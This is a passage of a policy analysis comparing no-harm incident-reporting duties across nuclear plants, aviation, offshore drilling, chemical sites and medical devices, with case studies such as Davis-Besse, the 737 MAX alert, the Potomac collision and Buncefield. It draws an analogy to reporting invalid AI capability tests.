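Four months later, Unit 1 at the South Texas plant lost grid power. The reactor shut down and the diesel generators started. The NRC calculated a probability of 4 in a million and classed the event as a precursor. It estimated that the Waterford fire was 1.5 times as dangerous but did not count it as a precursor, because thresholds differ between plants.

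An event can be a precursor even if nobody did anything seriously wrong. When a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC suspected a performance deficiency. It later dropped that finding and recorded only a minor maintenance violation, which it could not directly link to the failure. Analysts still calculated a probability of 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other, and counted both as precursors. Separating risk from blame is useful because an event caused by bad luck can reveal the same weakness as one caused by negligence.

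### What the yearly counts show

US plants issued 165 written event reports in 2024. NRC analysts discarded 141 at the first screening, examined the other 24, and found nine precursors. Inspectors identified a tenth precursor, the failure of a diesel generator at Waterford during a 24-hour test in October, after an estimated 94 days out of order. The plant had issued no written event report about it. This case shows why the NRC does not rely on operators' reports alone, though one case cannot establish how often precursors go unreported.

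The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Hunter finds no statistically significant increase and concludes that operators' efforts to manage risk are effective. The data are too sparse to support much confidence in that conclusion. With an average of 7.4 precursors a year, chance alone would typically change the annual count by two or three, so a gradual rise of a third could go unnoticed for years. Failed diesel generators were also involved in 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the programme's three-year record, set in 1990–1992.

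The NRC released another annual report in June 2026, covering 2025. Its separate report to Congress on abnormal occurrences in fiscal year 2025 included no events at commercial nuclear plants.

The scores measure only the risk of core damage. In 2024, for example, inspectors issued a finding about security at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, but the precursor programme excluded the finding because it did not affect that risk. The failure of every vent monitor at a plant would probably score close to zero for the same reason. A regulator that wants to know about a loss of assessment capability therefore needs a separate trigger for it.

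### The corroded reactor head

Davis-Besse had another serious failure 25 years after its relief valve stuck open. By 2001, inspectors had found cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel at every other US plant of its type, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group. Coolant that leaks through such cracks contains boric acid, which corrodes steel. NRC staff prepared an order for Davis-Besse to shut down by 31 December 2001 and inspect its nozzles. FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, said the plant could operate safely until a planned shutdown at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order, and the plant ran until 16 February 2002.

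The inspection then revealed that acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the vessel head, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. Nobody had been harmed, and the lining had not burst.

In 1977 other plants had needed a warning from Davis-Besse, but this time Davis-Besse did not use the one it had from them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy explained that staff knew the nozzles would crack eventually but expected to see the problem elsewhere first because the plant was relatively new. The NRC replied that the company had treated an unlikely event as one that "can't happen". *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, called on the NRC to resolve the issues behind the shutdown more aggressively.

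The reporting rules cover this kind of damage. Under 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(ii)(A), an operator must call the NRC if the plant's condition, including its main safety barriers, is seriously degraded. But the operator could not report the damage until somebody looked under the deposits on the vessel head. The NRC could have ordered an inspection based on the evidence from other plants, but it decided to wait.

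### When the safety analysis is wrong

The second half of the same provision requires an operator to report when the plant is in an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety", even if all the equipment is intact. The operator must telephone within eight hours and follow up in writing. Because the safety analysis did not cover such a condition, nobody has shown that the safety systems could cope with it.

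Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small leaks, such as one through a relief valve. Yet the Reactor Safety Study, a government assessment published in 1974, had found that small leaks were much more likely and could lead to the same damage. According to the President's Commission, the study's estimates implied that the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island during the 400 or more reactor-years that US plants had already operated. The plant's licence review had also predicted that hydrogen inside the containment building would not reach a significant level for weeks after a large break. In the accident, enough hydrogen for a burn or explosion accumulated within ten hours.

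In 2000 the NRC narrowed the requirement to report flaws of this kind. Until then, operators had to report any condition outside the plant's design basis, the set of conditions its designers had planned for. This required little judgement about how serious the condition was. The NRC deleted the requirement to reduce reports of events with little safety significance, and proposed a narrower duty to report degraded components that might have counterparts elsewhere in the plant. Nearly all of the 27 comment letters came from plant operators, and most opposed the proposal strongly. The objectors argued that staff would have to screen every component failure and that the proposed term "significantly degraded" was too vague.

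The final rule instead requires a report when a single cause could have stopped two or more safety systems from working, and it expressly includes the discovery of an inadequate analysis. For example, a plant might use one calculation to determine how much heat a type of electrical relay can withstand, then install those relays in both its emergency pumps and the valves that seal the containment. If the calculation is wrong, both systems could fail together in an accident. The operator may have to report the error even if every relay has worked so far. The NRC expected this rule to produce fewer reports than the one it replaced, so operators no longer report some errors that they would once have reported to the agency.

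Another provision, 10 CFR 50.46(a)(3), covers errors in the models that predict whether emergency cooling would keep the fuel from overheating. It judges an error's importance by how much the error changes the predicted fuel temperature. This threshold is useful because whether an error is "significant" can be calculated rather than argued about. The Department of Energy, which oversees government nuclear sites, has its own rules in 10 CFR Part 830. They address a "potential inadequacy" of the safety analysis, a term that covers suspected flaws as well as proven ones.

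### Why an invalid AI test is more like a faulty analysis

Staff can usually recognise a broken control-room display at once, and repairing it restores the information they had lost. The decisions they made while it was working remain sound.

A faulty analysis keeps producing plausible answers, so it may have been wrong for years, and every decision that relied on it is open to question. The indicator light at Three Mile Island was similarly misleading because it worked as designed but showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

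An AI developer would be in much the same position if it released a model because a test had found no dangerous capability, and later discovered that the testing software had been cutting off the model's answers. The developer would have lost its grounds for believing that the release was safe. It would have to fix the software and run the test again, and the result might be different. A reporting duty that applied only when tests were unavailable would not cover this case, because the test ran and produced a score. A duty like the nuclear rules on faulty analyses would apply once the developer discovered that a result it had relied on was wrong.

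The temperature threshold for emergency-cooling models is harder to copy for AI. Reactor engineers can rerun a model and express the effect of an error in degrees. AI tests have no common unit for how much an invalid score changes the risk, so a rule would need another measure, such as whether the score had supported a decision to release the AI model.

### The problem of discovery

A duty to report an error once it is discovered depends on someone recognising the error. In November 2002, Davis-Besse's operator told the NRC that debris could clog the plant's emergency cooling system during an accident. The weakness had existed since the plant opened in 1977. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, NRC inspectors found that the operator should have noticed it on two earlier occasions. In 1976, the reactor's designer warned in a letter that it could not vouch for some of the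 paint used in the plant, and in 1998 the operator itself requested information about the cooling system. If the time limit for reporting had started when the operator received the letter, the report would have been about 26 years late.

Staff may also know about a gap in the analysis and decide that they need not report it. After Three Mile Island, the NRC investigated why Babcock & Wilcox had not reported that certain formal analyses were missing. All the employees it interviewed, two of them under oath, said they had not considered the information important to safety or reportable under the company's procedures. Two believed that the utility already knew. In November 1979 the company widened its procedures to cover matters with "safety implications".

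Both cases suggest that a rule on faulty analyses should define when an operator is considered to have discovered an error, for example when a supplier questions the analysis in writing. Otherwise, a careful company that regularly reports errors will look worse than a competitor that never rechecks its work and so has nothing to report.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in 2026, would let operators make some changes to their methods of analysis that now require the agency's prior review. In return, operators would have to run an acceptable programme for checking their models against evidence and quantifying the uncertainty. The NRC would then review fewer methods before plants used them, and would depend more on operators to find and report their own mistakes.

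## Aviation: serious incidents, lost instruments and unused warnings

Nuclear operators often have to judge whether a loss is "major", or whether a condition "significantly" degrades safety, before they know whether to report it. Aviation regulators leave less to judgement by publishing lists of reportable events, many of which a crew can recognise without analysis.

### The American list

The US list is in 49 CFR 830.5. According to eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, the government's online text of the rule, the operator of a civil aircraft must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident or a listed "serious incident". (The EU AI Act uses the same term with a different meaning.) The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. "Accident" is a harm trigger, because somebody must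 have died or suffered serious injury, or the aircraft must have suffered substantial damage. Most of the serious incidents are no-harm triggers:

- a flight control system malfunctions or fails
- a required crew member is too ill or injured to work
- a turbine engine throws out debris other than through the exhaust, or a propeller sheds all or part of a blade
- a fire breaks out in flight, or two aircraft collide in flight
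- the aircraft causes more than $25,000 of damage to other property
- a large multi-engine aircraft loses thrust from two or more engines, comes to depend on backup electrical power or its last hydraulic system, or has to be evacuated through its emergency exits
- more than half of certain cockpit displays lose all their information
- the crew has to obey an instruction from the collision-avoidance system to avert a substantial risk of collision
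- a helicopter's rotor blades need major repair or replacement after damage
- an airliner uses a taxiway or the wrong runway to land or take off, or somebody has to act at once to avoid a collision on a runway

The reporting trigger for cockpit displays covers a loss of assessment capability, because pilots use these screens to judge the aircraft's speed, height and attitude. The NTSB added it in 2010 along with four other types of reportable incident, according to the Federal Register (2010). In a cockpit with six such displays, a report is required once four have gone blank. The rule excludes flickering but sets no minimum duration, and it makes no exception for aircraft whose standby instruments still work. The NTSB can therefore learn that a cockpit's main instruments are unreliable while the pilots still have a backup, whereas a nuclear plant reports a lost capability only when no method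 of doing the job remains.

A fixed fraction is easy to apply, but it ignores which screens have failed. If three of the six go blank, the operator does not have to report it under this trigger, even if those three were the most important. The trigger also requires a "complete loss of information", so it would probably not cover a screen that shows a false airspeed.

The collision trigger requires more judgement, because the crew must decide whether the aircraft would have been at substantial risk if they had ignored the instruction.

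The first notification can be brief, covering basic facts such as the aircraft's position and the nature of the event, as far as the operator knows them. After an accident the operator must file a written report within ten days, but after a serious incident it files one only if the NTSB asks. In both cases it must preserve the flight recordings and maintenance records as far as possible. After a near miss, preserving these records may matter more than a written report, because there is no wreckage to examine.

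### The European list and just culture

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires individuals as well as companies to report occurrences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report an occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Their organisation then has 72 hours after learning of it to inform the national authority. A separate regulation, 2015/1018, lists the reportable occurrences, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

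Under the European rules, an organisation that has reported an event must also analyse it, decide what to do about any risk it finds, and tell the authority the results. An American operator has no comparable duty under 49 CFR 830.5, and its part may end with the first notification.

A law that requires people to report their own mistakes must specify how they will be treated afterwards. Europe's approach is "just culture", under which staff are not punished for honest errors that fit their training and experience, but can still be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. This should protect a controller who misjudges the gap between two aircraft, but not one who comes to work drunk.

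The boundary is harder to draw in less obvious cases. imibo's *European Union Regulations* quotes the two exceptions in Article 16(10): wilful misconduct, and a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The second sets a high bar for punishment, but somebody has to apply it after the event, so a person deciding whether to report cannot be certain of protection. The European Commission's review of the regulation's first five years found that organisations were submitting more reports, and more complete ones, but that the just-culture provisions had been difficult to put into practice.

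NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System offers narrower protection. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a violation from another source, such as radar or another pilot, it may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver and its deadline give pilots a reason to report before they know whether anybody else noticed.

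### An alert that did not work on most aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. An alert on the pilots' display should appear when the sensors disagree. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Boeing had told airlines the alert was standard on every MAX, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with a separate angle-of-attack indicator, which was an optional extra. About 80% of operators, including Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, did not buy the indicator and so flew without the alert, according to Aviation Today (2019).

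Boeing's engineers discovered the error within several months of the first deliveries in May 2017. The company reviewed it and decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the correction could wait for the next planned update of the display software. It did not tell the airlines or the FAA. Boeing later said that its senior leaders had not taken part in the review.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how a faulty sensor had sent false readings to MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack is too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

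Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued a directive the next day. Both described the alert as available only on aircraft with the optional indicator. According to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019), Boeing told the FAA only after this that its engineers had found the error in 2017, at least ten months earlier. In December a Boeing safety board reconsidered the question and upheld the company's original conclusion, according to the Boeing statement that ASDNews (2019) republished. Boeing issued that statement in May 2019, two months after the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX brought the death toll to 346. Much of this chronology rests on Boeing's own account.

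Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, although it did not push the nose down. The aircraft had flown with the faulty sensor before, and the alert would have given the earlier crew something specific to report to the mechanics. The FAA's more limited comment, quoted in Claims Journal's *Boeing Held Off for Months on Disclosing Faulty Alert on 737 Max* (2019), was that earlier communication with airlines would have helped to reduce or eliminate confusion.

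49 CFR 830.5 did not require Boeing to report the error, because the rule applies to aircraft operators and covers events in operation. No screen had gone blank on the affected aircraft, and the alert had never worked, so it had not broken down. The airlines could not have reported the problem because Boeing had not told them about it.

Under 14 CFR 21.3, manufacturers must also report a defect to the FAA once they determine that it has caused, or could cause, one of the events listed in that rule. The list includes fires, engine failures and the failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument, but it does not mention angle-of-attack alerts. On the wording of the rule, Boeing probably had no duty to report the missing alert, because it would first have had to conclude that the defect could lead to a listed event, and its review had concluded that safety was unaffected.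 Whether Boeing could deliver aircraft that differed from their approved design is a separate question.

The trigger missed the error because it depended on the company's own opinion of how much the error mattered. A manufacturer has commercial reasons to decide that a fault is minor. The House committee published a 2013 email in which a Boeing employee warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. The email concerned MCAS rather than the alert, and Boeing denies that it hid MCAS from the FAA, but the email is still a reason not to let a manufacturer's view of a fault determine whether it is reported to the regulator.

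The error would have come to light if manufacturers had instead been required to report any cockpit warning that they had described as standard but that did not work. Boeing's engineers had established in 2017 that one such warning did not work, whatever they thought of its importance. This rule would also produce reports of trivial faults, so it would need to be limited to warnings or other functions that the regulator had named in advance.

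### Close encounters near Reagan airport

Pilots, controllers and computers recorded a danger near Reagan National Airport in Washington for years before it led to any deaths. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. In its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB calculated that a helicopter flying over the shoreline at 200 feet, the route's maximum height, would have passed about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

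After the collision, the Board formed a group to find out what records of close encounters already existed. Some of these records came from ASIAS, an FAA-supported programme that pools safety data from airlines and other participants.

| Record | What it counted near the airport | Period | Total | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar data analysed by ASIAS | Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA and ASIAS |
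| The same data | Less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | FAA and ASIAS |
| FAA traffic-flow data | Aeroplane and helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 500 feet of each other | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 | FAA |
| Airliners' flight data | Collision-avoidance instructions set off by helicopters | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | Airlines and ASIAS |
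| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Near misses of any kind | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | Army |

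The 15,214 figure is not a count of near misses. A nautical mile is about 1.85 kilometres, and the radar data do not show whether a pilot could see the other aircraft and had agreed to keep clear of it. This legal practice is called visual separation, and controllers at the airport relied heavily on it. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are stronger evidence of danger. The records also overlap, because several people may have reported the same event.

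Nobody had defined when two aircraft were too close. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the Board that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones.

People reported far fewer encounters than the radar detected. The traffic-flow data suggest 50 to 70 encounters a year within 500 feet, depending on how many months the analysis covered, while airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Some pilots may never have seen the other aircraft, and others may have considered a close pass under visual separation normal.

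One common measure made Reagan airport look safer than average. Collision-avoidance systems issued 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationwide. But below 900 feet, the system on most airliners does not instruct a descending crew to manoeuvre, because its designers wanted to limit false alarms. It still gives a simpler traffic alert at lower heights, and the PSA crew received one about 20 seconds before the collision. About half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save those alerts for later analysis.

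49 CFR 830.5 has the same gap. Its collision trigger applies only when the collision-avoidance system issues an instruction, so it excludes near misses that happen too low for the system to issue one. PSA's manual similarly required pilots to report instructions but not alerts.

### Why the warnings changed nothing

The FAA's air traffic organisation had more of the data than anyone else. One of its programs continuously scanned radar tracks and scored the risk of each encounter, based on how close the aircraft were, how close they were likely to come and how fast they were converging. Staff then reviewed the riskiest encounters. The program flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers classed none of them as near midair collisions. The NTSB found that the reviewers had mostly checked for rule violations, but aircraft under visual separation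 could come dangerously close without breaking a rule.

The FAA used its traffic-flow data mainly to study efficiency. Analysts did not use the data to check how high helicopters flew on Route 4 until after the collision. Of 523 flights in the previous 13 months on the stretch that included the crash site, 260 had exceeded the height limit at least once.

Other organisations had less information. PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and compared its data with those of other airlines, but it had no access to the FAA's radar-based measures of how close aircraft came to each other, and new data took three to six months to appear in the ASIAS displays. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or request FAA data. Defence policy also required a programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, but the Army had none because nobody had funded it. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that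 they were setting off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator learned that it was doing so, it changed its procedures.

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and a working group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The group repeated the proposal in later years, but FAA managers did not adopt it, and members recalled receiving no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused, saying the term applied to movements on the ground. The FAA's own rules required a review of the chart every year, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had done one.

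Fear of punishment explains only part of this. Some air traffic staff told investigators that they feared retaliation, and a safety specialist who spoke only after she retired described mandatory reports that staff had never filed. But the tower's controllers were comfortable using their confidential reporting scheme. Army pilots also felt free to raise concerns with their superiors, yet pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no formal hazard reports in the year before the collision. The Board cited research in which pilots gave other reasons for not reporting, including the effort involved and doubt that a report would change anything. The controllers' experience at Reagan airport gave some support to that doubt.

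The warnings seem clearer now than they were at the time, because investigators knew where to look after the collision. The FAA had no standard measure of proximity, so it could not easily have compared Reagan with other airports, but it already had the data to create such a measure. After the collision, it used similar data to examine helicopter routes at other airports and identified hazards there too.

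The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision. The NTSB has since recommended that the agency define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify the operators involved. A stricter duty on pilots to report would probably have achieved less, because the FAA already had thousands of records and was not required to answer the controllers who had told it what to change.

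## Failed safety equipment on oil platforms, in chemical plants and in medical devices

An airliner's cockpit has only a few main displays, so a regulator can specify how many must go blank before the operator has to report. Oil platforms and chemical plants have many more safety devices, which differ from site to site, and medical device makers sell thousands of different products. Regulators in these industries need a more general rule for which failures must be reported when nobody has been hurt.

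### Critical equipment on oil platforms

The European Union's offshore safety directive, 2013/30/EU, requires member states to make operators report certain events. The annex listing these events, reproduced in the UK's *Sharing of information and transparency* (2020), includes the failure of a "safety and environmental critical element". These elements are the parts of a platform that prevent a major accident or limit its consequences, and those whose failure could help to cause one. The operator identifies them in the risk assessment in its report on major hazards, which it must submit to the national authority before the platform starts work.

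*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1112/2014* (2014) applies to companies directly, unlike a directive, which governments must first put into national law. Within ten working days of the event, an operator must report "any loss or non-availability" of a critical element that requires immediate remedial action, even if nothing leaks or burns and no one is injured. The European Commission's stated aim is to give governments advance warning that safety barriers may be deteriorating.

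The reporting form covers equipment such as fire and gas detectors, emergency shutdown valves, firewater pumps and lifeboats. The duty therefore extends to some losses of assessment capability. For example, an operator would have to report the loss of a platform's gas detection if the detectors needed immediate repair. The operator also has to give preliminary causes and lessons within the same ten days.

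However, the form is narrower than the trigger. The European Commission's form, as reproduced by the Danish authorities, has only two options for how the failure came to light, a report by the independent verifier or a major accident. The verifier is an outside expert who checks that the critical equipment is suitable and that the operator is testing it on schedule. If a technician employed by the operator found a dead detector on an ordinary round, the trigger would cover the discovery, but the form has no box for it. The operator could conclude that it need not report the failure, and some of the earliest warnings would then go unreported.

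The phrase "immediate remedial action" also leaves room for judgement. An operator that believes a repair can wait until next month may decide it has nothing to report.

More urgent situations have shorter deadlines. If an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the operator must take suitable measures, such as suspending the work, and tell the authority within 24 hours of taking them. If there is an immediate risk of a major accident, the operator must notify the authorities without delay.

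The UK kept these arrangements after leaving the EU. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reporting of offshore oil and gas incidents* (2016, revised 2022) tells operators to telephone about incidents that could escalate into a major one and to file the form within ten working days. Operators who do not yet have all the information must send a partly completed form and finish it later.

### Blowout preventers in the United States

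A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves and cutting blades on top of an oil well. Crews use it to seal the well if oil or gas starts to escape uncontrollably. In 2010 the blowout preventer beneath the *Deepwater Horizon* rig in the Gulf of Mexico failed to seal the well, and an explosion on the rig killed 11 people.

US law now requires operators to report failures of blowout preventer (BOP) systems, whether or not a well was in danger. The rule, 30 CFR 250.730(c), defines a failure as "any condition that prevents the equipment from meeting the functional specification". According to eCFR's *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components?* (2026), the operator must give written notice within 30 days of discovering and identifying the failure. It must also start an investigation within 90 days of the failure and finish it within another 120 days. eCFR's *What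 SPPE failure reporting procedures must I follow?* sets a similar 30-day deadline for reporting failures of certain safety valves on producing wells.

This test requires much less judgement than the European one. An engineer compares the equipment with its specification and does not have to decide whether the fault was urgent or what it might have caused, so a small leak from a seal can count.

Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing* gives 1,129 component failures reported in the Gulf in 2017, the first full year of the scheme. They came from 45 of 59 rigs, an average of about 25 for each rig that reported any. Seven of the 25 active operators reported none, but the total does not show whether they had better equipment, did less drilling or failed to report.

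The operator must also send each notice and analysis to the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns of recurring faults, but the rule does not require the manufacturer to warn other operators, which Babcock & Wilcox failed to do before Three Mile Island. If the manufacturer tells the operator that it has changed the design, the operator has 30 days to report the change to the regulator.

The regulator may not see the individual reports. In 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), then the offshore safety regulator, agreed with the Bureau of Transportation Statistics to create SafeOCS, a confidential scheme for voluntary near-miss reports. The two agencies extended it in 2016 to the mandatory reports on blowout preventers, according to SafeOCS's *Well Control Failure Reporting Guidance Document*. The statistics bureau must by law keep the data confidential. In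 SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2025), it told operators that this protected their reports from release to the public and to BSEE.

A regulator needs to know which rig has a faulty blowout preventer before it can send an inspector there. BSEE (2022) proposed to end the option of reporting only to a third party, and its 2023 rule required operators to send failure data to both BSEE and the third party. Yet in 2025 SafeOCS was still telling operators to submit their reports directly to the statistics bureau as BSEE's designee.

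In February 2026 the regulator proposed to reverse the 2023 change. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) would have an operator report only to the third party if there was one, and would give the operator 120 days instead of 90 to start its investigation. BSEE argued that this would remove duplicate paperwork, that the agency would still have access to "equipment failure results and trends", and that the longer deadline would reduce pressure to bring equipment to the surface prematurely. It estimated that the whole proposal, including a change to the paperwork for independent experts, would save the industry $43,441 a year.

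That saving is small compared with the loss of identifiable reports. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but the case for confidentiality is weaker here than in a voluntary scheme because operators must report anyway. As of 11 August 2026, the rule still required reports to both bodies and a start within 90 days. The government had by then merged BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration, but Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration* notes that the existing regulations remain in force.

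### Near misses and dangerous occurrences at chemical plants

The main EU law on chemical accidents is the Seveso III Directive, 2012/18/EU, named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. Several of its provisions mention near misses, but none of them requires an operator to report each one to the authorities.

Operators must inform the national authority of a major accident, which the directive defines as a major emission, fire or explosion leading to serious danger. An accident can qualify even if nobody is hurt. Member states must then inform the European Commission of major accidents that meet the criteria in Annex VI, such as a death or a release of at least 5% of a quantity set for each substance. Under the same annex, they should also notify the Commission of near misses they regard as "of particular technical interest".

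This near-miss provision is addressed to governments. It uses "should" instead of "shall", and each government decides which near misses are interesting. A government also cannot pass on a near miss it has never heard about.

The operator must have an internal system for reporting and investigating near misses, "particularly those involving failure of protective measures". Inspectors can examine this system, and the directive requires them to investigate near misses as soon as possible. But unless national law goes further, a company can comply while keeping the record of a failed alarm in its own files until an inspector asks for it.

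Britain's list of "dangerous occurrences" is mandatory for companies. Under the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013, known as RIDDOR, the responsible person, usually whoever controls the premises, must notify the authorities by the quickest practicable means and send a report within ten days. Many of the listed events need not have injured anyone:

- a load-bearing part of a crane or other lifting equipment fails
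- a pressure vessel fails in a way that could kill someone
- at least 500 kg of flammable liquid or gas escapes suddenly in the open air
- breathing apparatus malfunctions during a test immediately before use, if the fault would have put the wearer at significant risk

The entry on breathing apparatus covers safety equipment that fails a test without endangering anyone. Most of the other entries apply only when something collapses, burns, bursts or escapes. The general list has no entry for a tank gauge that sticks or an alarm that would not sound.

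### The fuel depot at Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. Staff watched the level on a gauge. If the tank got too full, a separate high-level switch was supposed to sound an alarm and stop the delivery.

The gauge stuck soon after 3 a.m. and showed a constant level while petrol kept flowing into the tank. The gauge's own alarms did not sound because they depended on the same reading, and the independent switch also failed. Petrol began to spill from the top of the tank at around 5.30, and more than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour exploded at 6.01. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring offices were almost empty.

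*Buncefield: Why did it happen?*, the official account that British regulators published in 2011, found that the tank's gauge had stuck 14 times, or about once a week, between 31 August 2005, when the tank returned to service after maintenance, and the day of the explosion. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. They logged only some of the failures as faults, and the maintenance contractor never established why the gauge kept sticking.

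The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position after each test. The people who installed and operated the switch did not understand what the padlock was for, so they left it off, and the switch could not work. Unlike the gauge, the switch gave staff no sign that anything was wrong.

No general duty that now applies to a British fuel depot would clearly have required a report of the sticking gauge. The table shows how the present rules would apply to the three stages of the accident. The offshore rules do not cover fuel depots, so their rows show the result if the same tests were extended to depots by law.

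| Duty | Who has to report | Gauge sticks | Switch is out of action | Petrol overflows but does not ignite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seveso III, major accidents | Operator, to the national authority | No | No | Yes, if it creates serious danger |
| Seveso III, near misses | Government, to the Commission | Only if the government knows and finds it of technical interest | Same | Same, unless it meets the criteria for a major accident |
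| British dangerous occurrences | Company | No | No | Yes, from 500 kg |
| EU offshore test, if extended | Operator | Probably, if the gauge is a critical element and needs immediate repair | Yes, once discovered | Yes |
| US blowout-preventer test, if extended | Operator | Yes, each time | Yes, once discovered | Not for the spill itself |

Britain has left the EU and now applies its own version of the Seveso rules. The EU directive requires a government to notify the Commission of a petrol spill of at least 1,250 tonnes. About 190 tonnes escaped at Buncefield, so if the wind had dispersed the vapour, the quantity alone would not have required notification.

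The US test would have produced the clearest warning, because a gauge that shows the wrong level does not meet its specification. By December the regulator could have had more than a dozen notices about one instrument, but someone would still have had to notice the pattern and act on it. The depot's own supervisors already had most of this information and did not replace the gauge.

A reporting duty would not have revealed the disabled switch, because nobody on site knew about it. Only a proper inspection or test could have found it. A test must also leave the equipment in working order, which the test here failed to do. This is a good argument for the EU's independent verifier, who can look for failures that nobody has noticed.

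After the explosion, the official investigation board recommended that the fuel storage industry collect data on overfilling, equipment failures and defects in alarm systems, and share the lessons. That would address the gap between sites, but a recommendation to an industry carries less force than a legal duty on each operator.

### What if the malfunction happened again?

In the United States, 21 CFR Part 803 requires a medical device manufacturer to report a malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the device, or a similar one that it sells, "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" should the malfunction recur. A malfunction is any failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise work as intended.

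Suppose a hospital technician tests an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, and finds that its alarm does not sound when the tube is blocked. The technician tells the manufacturer, which must then assume that the alarm will fail again, perhaps on a pump giving a patient a drug to maintain blood pressure. If another failure would be likely to cause death or serious injury, the manufacturer must report the fault, even though no patient was connected during the test.

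The word "likely" could exclude many dangerous faults. If an alarm's failure to sound led to serious injury one time in 200, few people would ordinarily call injury likely. The FDA's 2016 guidance for manufacturers sets a lower threshold, under which a malfunction is reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote". It also treats some failures as reportable because of what the device does, including malfunctions of life-supporting devices and malfunctions that stop a device from performing its essential function.

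Once a malfunction has caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, the FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again. The manufacturer then has much less discretion over what to report, and must report further malfunctions of the same kind even if they harm nobody. The presumption lasts until two years have passed without another death or serious injury from the malfunction, or until the manufacturer has valid data showing that the chance of another is remote.

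Before the first injury, however, the test depends on the manufacturer's opinion, as it did with Boeing's missing alert. At Buncefield, an operator that believed its backup switch worked could honestly have said that a sticking gauge was unlikely to cause an explosion. A conditional test therefore needs to specify which safeguards the company may assume are working.

Manufacturers ordinarily have 30 calendar days to report an event after becoming aware of it. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. For a 30-day report, the company counts as aware as soon as any employee is, so it cannot postpone the deadline while a complaint moves between departments. Under the rules, a report is also not necessarily an admission that the device caused harm, which weakens one legal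 reason for not reporting.

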